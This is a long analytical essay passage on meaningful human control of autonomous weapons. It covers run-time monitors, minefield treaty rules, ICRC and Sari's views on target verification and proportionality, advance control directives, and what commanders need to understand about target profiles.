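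Run-time monitoring checks the weapon while it operates. When the recognition software proposes a strike, a small separate program checks the weapon's position, the time, the strike count and the time since the last contact. The program blocks any strike that would break a limit, and it also blocks the strike if any reading is missing. Arkin's ethical governor works similarly, but its conditions are much harder to measure. Because the monitor is small, engineers may be able to prove that it is correct, even if it checks the output of a neural network that nobody can fully explain.

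The monitor will still approve a wrong strike if it uses the same spoofed position as the rest of the software. It could compare the satellite position with one calculated from the weapon's own movements and lock the weapon if they disagree. This would catch a sudden false jump, but an enemy who shifted the satellite position slowly might make the difference look like ordinary error.

The US directive requires "rigorous" checks of hardware and software and realistic tests against enemies who adapt, but it does not specifically require mathematical proof. It used to state that these measures would "ensure" that weapons work as intended. The 2023 version replaced "ensure" with "provide sufficient confidence", which Scharre calls a softer requirement. A proof could justify "ensure" for software that counts strikes, but the softer wording is more realistic for a weapon's behaviour against an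 enemy trying to deceive it.

### When the limits are wrong for the place or the hour

A weapon can stay within every limit and still kill the wrong people. Suppose a commander chose a valley and the half hour before dawn because the rate of false matches would be 0.02, but the launch is late, a market has opened, and the rate is now 0.2. The expected number of false strikes rises from 0.1 to 1, and the chance of at least one rises from 9.5% to 63%, even though every proof about the software is still valid.

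Engineers distinguish verification, which establishes whether a system meets its specification, from validation, which establishes whether the specification suits the purpose. Engineers can verify a boundary check once for each version of the software. But before each mission, someone has to consider whether the boundary itself is suitable, because that depends on who is in the area that day.

Even a good choice can become outdated before the weapon strikes, for example if civilians move in next door to the target. In a 2019 statement that Article 36 quotes, the ICRC said that planning assumptions must have "continuing validity until the execution of the attack".

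Information about the target area ages from the last observation, not from the launch. Suppose a drone photographs a valley at five o'clock, the commander launches the weapon at six, and it searches from half past six until seven. The search lasts half an hour, but by the end the photographs are two hours old. If the chance of civilians entering the valley is 10% each hour, the chance that they have entered by seven is 19%.

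Software can limit this risk too, for example by blocking a search when the latest photograph is more than an hour old. Someone still has to choose the time limit, and an hour may be too long for a crossroads but needlessly short for a desert. Someone also has to examine the new photograph or trust software to do it.

Boulanin and colleagues doubt that limits on the weapon alone can ensure legal compliance in most combat, because fighting is too changeable. They would add controls on the surroundings, such as warning civilian ships to stay away, and human supervision in all but the most static and predictable settings. The experts at the 2019 workshop behind their study disagreed about why these controls are needed. Some thought better technology could one day solve the problems, while others thought the law requires people to make judgements in context, however good the technology is. Both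 groups accepted that, in practice, users need some control over the weapon's limits, its surroundings and its operation.

Their doubt is convincing for a busy road, where an unexpected vehicle can arrive within minutes, but less so for a ten-minute search of empty sea. Boulanin and colleagues accept that supervision might be unnecessary in some narrow cases, when a weapon attacks only objects and the other controls make the user certain enough that civilians are not at risk.

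### Fenced minefields

States have tried before to make a sensor-triggered weapon acceptable by controlling what can reach it. *Amended Protocol II*, in force since 1998, has 107 parties according to the United Nations' official status record, *Protocol on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Mines*. Under the treaty, anti-personnel mines that soldiers lay by hand must either meet the same self-destruction and self-deactivation standards as scattered mines or be kept inside a marked area, with military personnel to monitor it and a fence or other protection to keep civilians out. The treaty thus allows either a technical limit on time or a limit on area that people maintain.

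Soldiers must mark the mined area with durable markings that are visible to anyone about to enter, and take all feasible measures to stop others from removing or hiding them. Before the army abandons the area, it must clear the mines or hand the area over to another state's forces that accept these duties.

A separate rule lets soldiers go up to 72 hours without fencing off certain mines that throw fragments in one direction. The mines must be close to the unit that placed them, and military personnel must monitor the area to keep civilians out.

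An enemy advance can leave a minefield without a fence or guards while its mines still explode under anyone who steps on them. The treaty excuses an army from maintaining the fence and guards if enemy action forces it to give up the area and makes compliance impossible. The enemy's forces must then protect the area as far as feasible, but they may not know where the mines are, and they are busy fighting.

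Boulanin and colleagues conclude that fences and warning signs around minefields proved ineffective at reducing the risk to civilians. The Mine Ban Treaty, whose text the National Academies reproduce, nevertheless requires states to mark, monitor and fence mined areas under their control until they have destroyed the mines.

An autonomous weapon could improve on the mine by requiring a signal from the guards every hour and switching itself off if none arrived, so that it would not stay active after they fled. But the signal would have to come from someone who had checked the fence. If a computer in the guardroom sent it automatically, the weapon could stay active for weeks behind a fence with a hole in it.

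## Whether a decision written in advance is still a human decision

The computer in the guardroom may send its hourly signal without anyone checking the fence, but an engineer wrote the program and an officer chose to install it. Some people would say this makes every signal a human decision, and would say the same of every strike by an autonomous weapon.

### Software as a means of control

*Autonomous control is human control*, a 2018 post on the ICRC's blog, states this view clearly. Posts there do not represent ICRC policy, and the ICRC's official position is in some ways the opposite.

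The author argues that an autonomous weapon does not take a decision away from anyone, because a computer cannot make decisions in the way a person can. The weapon's control system is a computer running software that people wrote, and unless something malfunctions, that software determines everything the weapon does, including when it begins an attack. The commander only chooses between a decision that someone makes "live" during the attack and a decision process that people defined earlier.

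The process need not resemble human reasoning, as long as people defined it. The author also accepts that the kind of decision humans make may change. An operator might still pick out each target ("that tank, now"), or might make only broad choices, closer to setting a policy ("tanks in this valley for the next hour"), and leave the software to apply them.

This way of describing autonomous weapons keeps attention on people. If a weapon hits a bus, saying that the machine decided to do it can obscure the roles of the engineers who set the cut-off and the commander who sent the weapon there.

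But the fact that people wrote the software proves little on its own. People also chose the stiffness of a landmine's spring, and few would say they were in control when the mine killed a farmer years later. Under the author's more demanding test, control is meaningful only if people take whatever measures are necessary, human or technical, to make the operation follow the commander's intent and the law. The landmine fails this test even though people designed every part of it.

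Under this test, attackers may be able to meet their legal duties by relying on the weapon in some circumstances, but in others they may need "significant levels of direct human involvement". This is a large concession. Someone who accepts the whole argument could still agree that a person must supervise a weapon over a busy town, because the software could not meet the test there alone.

The author treats some objections as separate from control, including the argument from dignity and the worry that governments will go to war more readily if their own soldiers are safe. People who find these objections persuasive could require a minimum of human involvement for its own sake. The distinction seems useful, since Maya Brehm's objection to killing people by profile, for example, would apply even to a weapon that did exactly what its commander wanted.

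### Whose decision the software carries out

In a comment under the ICRC post, a reader asked whether a programmer's decision about how to build the software corresponds to the weapon's later assessment that a particular object is a military objective.

Suppose an engineer decided two years ago that the software should classify any object scoring above 0.9 as a tank. A commander decides to attack tanks in the valley, and the software gives a lorry a score of 0.91. The engineer chose the threshold and the commander chose to attack tanks, but neither decided to strike this lorry. A soldier who shoots at a lorry in poor light because he mistakes it for a tank also does something he did not intend, but he has considered evidence about that vehicle. When the software misclassifies the lorry, no person has considered the evidence about it.

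Another reader objected that programmers cannot control a machine that learns, because they cannot anticipate what it will learn. The reply was that developers would have to restrict the behaviour the weapon could learn, and test the learning parts like any other program, so that everything it learned stayed within the law. The reply did not settle whether developers must foresee every change or only keep the changes within acceptable limits. It also left open whether lawyers must review each new behaviour or the learning process itself.

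Keeping changes within limits is a more realistic aim, and a fixed second profile could help. A learned profile is harder to test "like any other program" without a definition of how a bus appears in sensor readings.

The problem also begins earlier than the reader suggested, because a network that stopped learning before delivery still follows a pattern nobody wrote. The radar networks in Shaya's tests could identify a vehicle from the ground around it, though no engineer had decided that they should. In such a case, engineers decide to accept a certain level of performance in testing. If an army then uses the network somewhere it performs much worse, it is hard to say whose decision its strikes carry out.

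### Tracking and tracing

The philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapted an account of free will and moral responsibility into a theory of control that does not depend on who wrote the software. The theory has two necessary conditions, which Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues call tracking and tracing in *Meaningful human control* (2021).

Tracking means that the whole system of people and machines responds to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues compare it to a thermometer, whose mercury moves when the temperature changes but not when only the humidity does. One could test a weapon the same way, by changing a single fact in the valley and seeing whether the weapon behaves differently. If a tank's crew climb out with their hands up, that is a moral reason to stop, so the weapon should hold fire. If they only throw a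 tarpaulin over the turret, no relevant reason has changed, so the weapon should behave as before. A profile based on heat and shape could fail both tests by striking the surrendering crew and sparing the covered tank.

Tracing means that people can trace the system's behaviour, abilities and possible effects back to a proper moral and technical understanding in at least one person who designs or interacts with it. Someone who supervises an automated car without knowing the traffic rules lacks that understanding.

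Neither condition requires anyone to act during the attack. A ship's gun that stops for every aircraft may track the relevant reasons better than an exhausted crew would. An operator who presses a button at every prompt may meet neither condition. To that extent, the theory supports the view that humans can exercise control through software.

But both conditions also involve things outside the code. Even if the weapon cannot detect a surrender, the system can still track that reason when a person watching can detect it. Tracing depends on what somebody understands, which code cannot guarantee. The tracing condition may also be hard to meet in a large organisation, where knowledge of the network and of the law may be split between an engineer and a commander. Read strictly, the condition requires "at least one" person to understand both.

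Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear who the relevant person is and how a machine should recognise a moral reason. They propose four properties to make the theory easier to apply, using automated cars and hiring software as examples. One is that designers should specify where the system ought to operate as well as where it can. Another is that a person's responsibility should be proportional to their ability and authority to control the system. A commander who has to answer for a weapon but had no say in its profile and could not stop it would lack control in this sense, even if the weapon worked well.

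### Directives written before the mission

In *Meaningful Human Command*, Devitt (2023) proposes a procedure for commanders to deliberate before the mission. This could give them the understanding that tracing requires. Devitt's reason is that people cannot deliberate while a machine acts in milliseconds, stop paying attention when it does almost nothing for weeks, and struggle to follow many machines at once.

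An "advance control directive" for a weapon would be modelled on the advance care directive, in which patients state what treatment they want if they later become unable to decide. A team of commanders, lawyers and technical experts would first run many simulated missions, slowing down fast systems so that people could follow each step and speeding up slow ones so that people could stay attentive. The commander would then sign the directive, which would describe the weapon and its weaknesses, the conditions it can operate in, the missions it may carry out, and the commander's goals and attitude to risk. It would also state who answers for which functions and what records the weapon must keep.

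For the valley, a directive might permit strikes on tanks before dawn and order the weapon to withdraw if its camera fails. Software could encode much of this, but not the discussions that led the commander to accept those terms. Devitt thinks the quality of those discussions affects whether the directive is valid. A patient's directive carries more legal weight after sustained, well-informed talks with doctors than after a single conversation. Similarly, a commander who saw only the favourable test results would not have given a properly informed authorisation.

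Devitt reports much evidence that advance care directives have failed to improve the outcomes that matter, although they have had some use, for example with dementia patients. Decisions near the end of life change quickly with the patient's condition, and discussing all the possibilities beforehand is extremely hard. Devitt responds that armies can restrict a machine to functions for which planning works, and that the machine cannot change its mind or depart from what people have authorised.

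Restricting the machine helps, but its inability to depart from the plan is also a weakness. When a patient's illness takes an unexpected course, doctors and relatives read the advance directive and ask what the patient would have wanted. Nobody interprets an autonomous weapon's instructions in this way. If a market opens in the valley and the instructions do not mention markets, the weapon still follows them as written for an empty road.

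The analogy is also imperfect because patients accept risks to their own bodies, while a commander imposes risks on other people. Devitt considers the related objection that commanders are not in physical danger from what they sign, and replies that they still risk legal responsibility and moral injury, the lasting distress of having taken part in something wrong. These risks may give commanders a reason to be careful, but the farmers in the valley have not consented to anything. Devitt claims only that any use of a weapon people consider justified should have a directive, not that the directive justifies the use.

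### Commanding a machine

Devitt calls this arrangement "meaningful human command", because command involves responsibility without constant direct control. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) use the phrase differently in another paper called *Meaningful Human Command*. They base it on mission command, a practice with roots in the Prussian army, in which commanders state the purpose, the limits and the acceptable risk, and let subordinates work out how to achieve the purpose. In Devitt's directive, people set out actions for situations they have considered, whereas a machine under mission command would choose its own actions within the commander's intent.

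Hepworth and colleagues take "control" to mean direct oversight with the ability to intervene. They think it defeats much of the purpose of autonomy because it requires a communications link that an enemy can jam and slows the machine to human speed.

They also examine which principles of mission command apply to machines. Mutual trust does not, because a machine cannot trust its commander, even though the commander may have confidence in the machine. Shared understanding, the commander's intent, orders and initiative apply only in part, and less well as the situation becomes more complex. Accepting risk applies best, since a machine can calculate risks.

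Mission command depends heavily on the principles that apply only in part. Suppose the order is to stop tanks from reaching a bridge. A lieutenant who sees that the bridge has collapsed will probably realise that the attack no longer has a purpose, but a weapon will stop only if someone programmed it to check the bridge. Commanders can give a lieutenant short orders because the lieutenant can fill in what they leave out. Someone has to write down much more for a machine, which brings the arrangement closer to Devitt's directive.

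A lieutenant can also refuse an unlawful order and answer for his choices. Hepworth and colleagues reject the idea that autonomous weapons leave a gap in responsibility, because a chain of people always makes the decisions that lead to their use. Someone is always in that chain, but giving the machine more freedom reduces what the commander can do about each strike without reducing the commander's responsibility for it. This conflicts with the principle that a person's responsibility should be proportional to their ability to control the system.

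### The four parts of target verification

All these accounts treat the decision to strike as a single act, performed by either a person or a program. Sari, a professor of international law, instead divides one legal duty, target verification, into parts and asks who performs each one.

He first argues that the duty concerns particular people and objects. An attacker who knows that mobile rocket launchers are military objectives may still not know whether the object on the screen is a launcher or a lorry. The treaty refers to "the objectives to be attacked", and courts have also looked at individual attacks. Dragomir Milošević, who commanded Bosnian Serb forces around Sarajevo, tried to justify attacks by the character of the zones where they took place. The appeal judges rejected this and held that attackers must distinguish civilian from military case by case. The Danish and Norwegian military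 manuals likewise state that the attacker must keep reassessing a target until the attack, even after it has been put on an approved list.

Sari finds four parts in the duty.

1. Gathering information about the possible target and the wider situation.
2. Assessing how reliable that information is.
3. Legal classification, which means deciding whether the target is a military objective that the attacker may lawfully strike.
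4. Confirming the individual target, which means establishing that the object about to be hit is the one the first three steps were about. Sari calls this "individuation".

In a planned NATO air strike, different people handle different parts of the targeting at different times. Analysts find and describe a possible target, and others check the intelligence. Staff then validate it as a lawful target, sometimes weeks before the strike, and a commander approves it. All of these people work from a description. The duty to verify the target is complete only when those carrying out the strike have identified the actual object with reasonable certainty, just before they attack.

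### Harpy and SPICE-250

To show how an autonomous weapon changes this division of work, Sari uses two examples based on real weapons.

The Harpy is an Israeli loitering munition for destroying air-defence radars. Its users can launch it into an area without knowing where any radar is. It circles, searches for radar emissions and compares each one with a library of known hostile systems. When it finds a match, it dives at the radar, but it breaks off if the radar stops transmitting.

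The SPICE-250 is an Israeli guided bomb with software that learns what a type of target looks like. In standard use, an operator assigns a particular target to each bomb, so the bomb has little to select. For his second example, Sari imagines a weapon of this kind that instead searches an area for mobile air defences and self-propelled guns whose positions nobody knows. It then ranks the ones it finds, divides the attack among them and tracks each chosen target until impact.

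| Part of verification | Weapon modelled on the Harpy | Weapon modelled on the SPICE-250 |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | People compile the library of radar signatures; the weapon detects emissions in the area | People define the target categories; the weapon searches the area and detects possible targets |
| Assessing reliability | People set the required certainty; the weapon checks each match against it | People set the required certainty; the weapon compares each object with learned features |
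| Legal classification | People decide before launch that hostile air-defence radars are military objectives | People decide before launch that both categories are military objectives |
| Confirming the individual target | The weapon does this when it matches an emission and attacks at once | The weapon does this after ranking its options, and must keep track of the target until it strikes |

The Harpy has fairly little to verify because the emission it detects also defines the category. If people have classified the radars correctly and the library is accurate, confirming one of them takes little further judgement. The second weapon relies on proxy features, which indicate less directly what an object is. It also has to detect when it is no longer tracking the same vehicle, for example when a self-propelled gun drives behind a barn and a tractor comes out. Sari adds that a weapon that adjusted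 its own profile or its required certainty would begin to redo the legal classification that people were supposed to have finished.

In both cases people complete the legal classification before launch, but they cannot confirm the individual target because nobody has yet found a particular radar when they activate the weapon. Better engineering would not change this. If they had found a radar and ordered the weapon to strike it, they would have selected the target themselves and the weapon would not be acting autonomously. On Sari's account, the duty of verification therefore always remains partly open after people activate an autonomous weapon.

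### Judging every possible strike beforehand

The ICRC starts from the same facts and reaches a different conclusion. If only people may determine whether an attack is lawful, and nobody intervenes in the choice of target after activation, people must make that determination before activation. Like Boulanin and colleagues, the ICRC treats each strike as an attack that begins at activation. It compares this with the treaty on mines, which applies several rules that usually govern attacks from the moment soldiers lay the mine.

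Commanders must assess "any and all possible strikes" over the whole area and period, and allow for reasonably foreseeable changes. The ICRC thinks this assessment is feasible only under strict limits. It would restrict autonomous weapons to targeting objects that are military by nature, in places without civilians or civilian objects, and would limit how long and over how large an area they operate. In its example, activating a weapon against troop carriers would be an indiscriminate attack if civilian vehicles could be expected to trigger it. Activating a weapon without knowing what else might trigger it would also be indiscriminate.

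The ICRC thinks the commander's duties continue after activation. It wants a human judgement beforehand, and people who can then monitor the weapon and reverse that judgement by stopping the weapon in time. In its view, neither advance instructions nor a built-in feature such as self-deactivation is enough on its own.

### A dilemma for the claim that machines may never decide

Sari challenges the view that legal determinations can never pass to a machine. The duty to verify targets includes confirming the individual target. If people cannot do this before activation and the machine is not allowed to do it afterwards, every autonomous weapon is unlawful, including the Harpy. The ICRC does not believe this, since it proposes to ban some autonomous weapons and restrict the others. But if any of these weapons can be lawful, a machine must be allowed to do at least part of what the duty requires.

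The ICRC published its position before Sari's paper appeared, but that position suggests a reply to the paper. It accepts that machines can carry out "certain technical tasks". A commander might determine that every object in a stretch of sea that could match the weapon's target profile tonight is an enemy warship. That legal judgement would cover every ship the weapon could strike, so picking out one of them would be a technical task. Similarly, once a pharmacist has established that every vial in a box contains the same vaccine, a nurse can take any of them without another medical judgement.

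Sari doubts that anyone can separate the technical from the legal so cleanly. He argues that a weapon that checks an emission against a library, to a specified level of certainty, is already gathering and assessing the information that the law requires. He is probably right, but the reply still works in the conditions the ICRC has in mind. If nothing in the area that could match is protected, the strike will be lawful whichever object the weapon hits. On a country road where a tractor might match, the lawfulness of the strike depends on how the weapon classifies that one vehicle. The ICRC would forbid using the weapon there. Its position is therefore consistent, but only because it rules out most situations in which confirming the individual target would matter.

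Much then depends on how strictly the commander must "ensure" that every possible strike is lawful. If the word is taken literally, a one-in-a-million chance of matching a fishing boat would forbid the attack. States rejected a duty that strict when they negotiated the treaty. The ICRC refers to reasonably foreseeable changes, which suggests that it does not mean "ensure" that literally either.

Sari finds nothing in the treaty that bars the people who plan or decide upon an attack from leaving verification to software. He also points out that the French text, "ceux qui préparent ou décident une attaque", is not limited to human beings. The French wording seems weak evidence, because the negotiators of the 1970s are unlikely to have chosen it with software in mind.

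A better textual argument on the other side, which Sari takes from the legal scholar Damian Copeland, is that the law presumes civilian status "in case of doubt", and doubt looks like a human state of mind. Sari replies that a weapon applies the presumption if it holds its fire whenever its confidence is below a set threshold, and that what matters is whether a reasonable commander would accept that threshold. This reply covers only the doubts that affect the confidence score. An officer might hesitate because the road is unusually busy for that hour, while the software still gives the vehicle a score of 0.97.

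Sari's reading limits what armies can delegate, because the duty to do everything feasible requires people to do any part of the verification that they can feasibly do more reliably than the machine. Suppose that an operator who looks at each image for 30 seconds reduces wrong identifications from five in 100 to one in 100. The operator has to look if the targets are tanks parked in a valley, since the delay would do little harm, but no such check is feasible for a missile ten seconds from a ship.

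The ICRC reaches much the same result for the parked tanks. If an attacker could feasibly use another weapon that allowed a person to intervene and so reduced civilian harm, the autonomous weapon's speed does not justify choosing it. The two positions differ in practice mainly over fast attacks in places where something protected might match the target profile. Sari would allow a machine to do all the verification in those attacks if it met the legal standard and the military benefit outweighed the likely humanitarian harm, but the ICRC would not.

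### Three options for proportionality

Sari argues that if nobody can confirm the individual target before launch, nobody can finish the proportionality assessment either, because the expected civilian harm depends on where the target is. Striking a radar on a bare hilltop may harm no one, but the same model of radar may stand beside a school.

The first option is to return the decision to people. The weapon finds the radar, sends them what its sensors show and waits for an answer. Sari thinks this will almost certainly slow the attack. The delay may not matter if the radar stays in place all day, but a radar that transmits for two minutes and then moves could escape. A weapon that has to wait for approval before every strike would also no longer be autonomous in the usual sense.

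The second is to have the machine make the assessment. Sari reports near-universal agreement that present AI systems cannot make the contextual and value judgements this requires. Even if that changes, as supporters can argue it may, someone would still have to choose how much harm is acceptable for a given advantage.

The third is the rule that the weapon breaks off its attack whenever it detects a risk to civilians, which avoids the assessment. But the weapon needs a sensor that can detect that risk, and a sensor that only picks up radar emissions would not detect the school.

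The ICRC's approach amounts to a fourth option, assessing the worst case in advance. If the most harmful possible strike would be proportionate against the least valuable target, then every possible strike is proportionate, and nobody needs to know which one will happen. Suppose the radars in an area are worth between 20 and 60 points of military advantage, no strike is likely to kill more than one civilian, and the commander accepts one death for every 10 points. The worst case is one death for 20 points, so every strike in the mission would be proportionate.

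Suppose one radar stands beside a school and a strike on it could kill 12 people. That strike would be disproportionate even at 60 points. The commander must exclude that location or give up the mission, although strikes on the other radars would be lawful.

A minimum value for the military advantage may be enough, although Sari would object that the advantage depends on the actual target. The ICRC itself allows a commander who sends loitering munitions against radars, as part of a larger attack on an air-defence system, to consider what each strike contributes to the whole. So a commander can sometimes complete the assessment before launch, but this means giving up some lawful strikes and depends on somebody knowing about the school.

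### The argument from discretion

Some lawyers accept a conclusion the ICRC wants to avoid, that autonomous weapons are unlawful. In a 2016 chapter that Sari cites, Eliav Lieblich and Eyal Benvenisti argue that the law of armed conflict requires attackers to exercise discretion and that automated systems cannot do so.

For example, an official who decides asylum applications may follow guidelines, but must still consider whether each case is an exception. A ministry that decided every case in advance by formula would abolish this discretion, even if the formula were usually right. If attackers owe a similar duty, a decision process written years earlier cannot fulfil it, because nobody considers whether this vehicle or this person is an exception.

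A decision written in advance can be early, general or both, and the argument from discretion is mainly against general decisions. A cruise missile may fly for an hour towards a building, and if nobody can recall it, it carries out a decision that nobody can revise, but someone did consider that building. With an autonomous weapon, the decision is also general, since it covers a category of things that nobody has looked at individually.

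The best reply is that states already tolerate some general decisions made in advance. An anti-vehicle mine explodes under whatever vehicle sets it off, without anyone first considering that vehicle. States restrict these mines but have not treated them all as unlawful. That would be strange if the law required discretion over each target. Defenders of the argument could answer that mines are an exception with their own treaty, and that their record is a reason not to extend the exception. This answer gives a good reason to change the law, but it is weaker evidence that the law already requires such discretion.

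Commanders exercise discretion when they choose the valley and the hour and write exceptions into the program. But they can write exceptions only for the cases they think of, and the main reason for giving anyone discretion is to deal with unforeseen cases.

### What the law allows and what machines can do

If a weapon made fewer mistakes than the best officers in every setting, Sari would allow it to do all four parts of verification wherever the military benefit justified it. The ICRC post's reasoning presumably leads to the same conclusion, unless people adopted a separate rule for reasons such as dignity. Lieblich and Benvenisti would still object, because the weapon would not be exercising discretion.

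The ICRC raises both kinds of objection. Its claim that people must determine lawfulness would still hold if such a weapon were invented, but its claim that target profiles cannot capture the context that determines a person's status is a prediction about technology, and the weapon would disprove it. Sari cites the legal scholar Diego Mauri, who similarly says that advances in machine learning may make objections of this kind obsolete.

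Even on Sari's reading, however, armies may delegate a task only if the machine can perform it to the standard the law sets for people. The radar networks whose accuracy fell from 97% to 23% on new terrain would meet none of the standards of certainty that governments have proposed, so an army could not rely on them to search unfamiliar terrain for self-propelled guns.

The Harpy has a different problem. It may recognise a hostile radar very reliably, and so verify its target, without providing any information about who is nearby. Its users would need some other way to find out about the school.

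## What operators and commanders need to understand about the targeting process

Users of a Harpy can take account of a school beside a radar only if they know that the weapon cannot detect schools. Under a 2018 text from the UN expert group, which Devitt quotes, operators should know a weapon's characteristics, be sure that these suit the environment, and have enough reliable information to make conscious decisions and comply with the law.

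Operators and commanders need good reasons for their beliefs about a weapon, even when those beliefs are true. Devitt starts from the traditional definition of knowledge as justified true belief. Suppose a commander believes that a weapon will ignore tractors, although nobody has tested it on them, and it does ignore one that drives past. The belief was true, but the commander had no good reason to hold it, so under this definition it was not knowledge.

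### What a commander has to know

A commander who is about to send a weapon to attack tanks in a valley for an hour needs to know:

- What will trigger a strike, including things nobody wants to hit. If the profile responds to engine heat, the commander has to know that lorries and tractors fit it too.
- How often the weapon errs in conditions like the present ones. An error rate from a dry road in summer may be badly wrong for the same road in snow.
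- What the weapon cannot sense. A heat sensor may find a vehicle without providing any sign that it is carrying wounded people.
- What the weapon does when someone stops it or its communications link fails, and how long a stop command takes to work.

Richard Moyes, writing for Article 36, accepts that a commander need not know the sensor values that make up a target profile, as long as they understand what those values mean in practice. A commander who does not know how hot a bus gets can do little with "it strikes engines above 80 degrees" but can act on "it strikes buses that have been running for 20 minutes."

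Somebody still has to know the values, to answer the commander's questions about objects that nobody tested, such as a diesel generator.

Moyes suggests legally requiring users to understand their weapons' target profiles, including which objects fit them without being military objectives. He thinks it would be "wholly unsatisfactory" for a commander to explain the destruction of civilian vehicles by saying they didn't know the vehicles fit the profile.

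### From the test range to the mission briefing

Commanders rarely test weapons themselves, so they depend on a chain of other people. Engineers and military testers measure what the weapon does. Lawyers then review it because, as *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes, Additional Protocol I requires a state to check that each new weapon is lawful before using it. Other people write the manual, train the operators and design the display. A staff officer may have five minutes to brief the commander on the morning of the attack.

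Official texts cover much of this chain. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) reports that the original US directive combined testing with the preparation of training, doctrine and procedures. The UN group's draft text of December 2025 (CCW GGE LAWS, 2025) would have states ensure that people understand a weapon's capabilities and limitations through testing, including realistic simulations, and through guidance, training and instructions for operators and the chain of command.

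Moyes gives an example of how the chain can fail. A weapon recognises the heat and shape of vehicle engines in general, but testers try it only on certain armoured vehicles, and the commander then hears that it targets only armoured vehicles. This could be an honest mistake. The testers can truthfully report that the weapon found armoured vehicles, and a manual writer might then add the word "only" after mistaking the list of tested vehicles for a list of everything the weapon recognises. The reviewing lawyers would miss the error if they had the same test report and did not ask about lorries.

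How much a test shows about false matches on lorries depends on how many lorries it includes. If a profile matches a share *f* of lorries, the chance that none of *n* test lorries matches is (1 − *f*)^*n*. With *f* at 5% and 60 lorries, that chance is about 5%, so a test with no matches is fairly good evidence that the rate is no higher than 5%. But a 5% rate would still mean nine false matches on a road with 180 lorries. Testers would need about 3,000 lorries for equally good evidence that the rate is no higher than 0.1%. With no lorries in the test, the chance of no matches is 1 whatever *f* is, so the result is equally consistent with a profile that matches every lorry and one that matches none.

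Something like this seems to have happened with British anti-vehicle mines. The *New Statesman* accused the Ministry of Defence of not having found out that a child could set them off, in the headline of the 2002 report on skipping children that Moyes quotes.

Test results for learned profiles can also mislead because of how engineers choose the test data. *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) describes the common practice of randomly splitting one dataset into training and test data. If a team filmed all its vehicles in one desert during one dry week, both parts contain the same desert. The accuracy figure may be correct for that desert, but if a manual gives the figure without naming the place, a commander may apply it elsewhere.

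Even accurate knowledge of a system can go out of date when engineers update the software. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) points out that engineers may retrain a system within months or weeks, before anyone has fully reviewed the previous version. An update can also reduce errors on average while making one kind more common. Suppose the old version wrongly matches 5% of lorries and 5% of tractors, and the new one wrongly matches 1% of lorries and 15% of tractors. On a road with 90 lorries and 10 tractors, the expected number of false matches falls from 5 to 2.4. During the harvest, with 10 lorries and 90 tractors, it rises from 5 to 13.6. An operator who knows only that the new version is more accurate would not be prepared for that increase.

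Secrecy can keep knowledge from the people who need it. A manufacturer may want to keep its training data from competitors, and an army has good reason to hide its weapons' weaknesses from an enemy. But if a weapon mistakes covered lorries for missile launchers, its crew needs to know. The army can warn operators about the error without revealing its cause, although even the warning would help an enemy who captured the manual.

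Staff turnover can erase knowledge about a weapon without anyone noticing. An operator may learn over a year that the weapon performs badly near a certain factory chimney, and then move to another post. Unless someone has written this down, the replacement will know only what is in the manual.

### Weights, radar signatures and networks

How much a user can predict without further tests depends on the kind of profile.

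| Profile | What a user can predict | Likely surprises | A useful question before activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight threshold | Most objects of known weight | A running person presses down with more than their weight | What passes here that is heavy enough? |
| Library of radar signatures | Whether a radar in the library should match | Someone else in the area uses the same model of radar | Who else here has a radar on the list? |
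| Neural network | Ordinary examples in conditions like those in testing | New ground, an unfamiliar angle, or an object that does not look like the target to a person | Has anyone tested it on this traffic, in this place? |

Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026) found, in *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, that complexity does not always prevent people from predicting what a program will do. They showed each of 1,250 people social media posts ranked by one of 25 algorithms. After some practice with feedback, participants predicted which of two new posts the algorithm would rank higher, so guessing would have been right half the time.

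Participants' predictions were right 85% of the time when an algorithm met three conditions, and 54% of the time when it failed at least one. The conditions were that people could readily think of the concept behind the ranking, that the concept was a single idea, and that the algorithm applied it much as they would. Ranking posts by their share of commas is very simple, but hardly anyone thinks of it. People could predict a large language model's ratings of writing quality fairly well, although nobody could follow the calculation.

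A network that recognises tanks easily meets the first two conditions, because "tank" is a familiar, single idea. It fails the third if it has learned to recognise a tank partly from the field around it, as radar networks can, because a soldier would not apply the idea that way. The soldier cannot tell this from the label "tank" on the screen. A weight threshold can also fail the third condition slightly, since most people think of a child's weight as what the scales show.

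Wood and Rebera argue that users may be unable to set operating limits that prevent a network's mistakes, because they may not know which mistakes are possible. A commander who knows that snow causes errors can keep the weapon locked when it snows, but cannot set a similar limit for a particular pattern of ploughed earth if nobody has noticed that it causes errors.

### Explanations, confidence scores and training

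Researchers have tried several ways of helping users, and many experiments measure whether people accept good advice and reject bad advice, which matters most for decision-support systems. Before activating an autonomous weapon, the user has to predict what it will do, so experiments that test users' predictions are more relevant.

*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 200 people predicted how a simulated AI would sort wavy lines into two classes. Colours marked the part of each line that supposedly decided the answer. Participants practised on 20 lines with feedback, then predicted 20 more without it. Their accuracy was 69% when the colours marked exactly the right part, 54% when the marked area overlapped it by 70%, and 53% when the overlap was 55%. Guessing would give 50%. At 85% overlap, accuracy was 63%, but this result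 was too uncertain to show whether small inaccuracies in the marking matter.

The average was 69%, but some people did very well while others stayed close to guessing. Only 14 of the 51 people given perfect explanations could describe the pattern that determined the class. Real networks are harder to understand because the usual methods of explaining them are approximate and users cannot check how accurate an explanation is. According to *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), people predicted an image classifier's decisions less accurately with uninformative explanations than with none.

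Explanations can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), seeing an AI's prediction improved participants' accuracy, but adding its explanation raised only their confidence. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes an experiment by Steyvers and colleagues with 301 participants, in which longer explanations made people more confident in a language model's answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. A commander who gains confidence but not accuracy could be worse off than one who knows nothing, because a commander who feels ignorant may at least ask an engineer.

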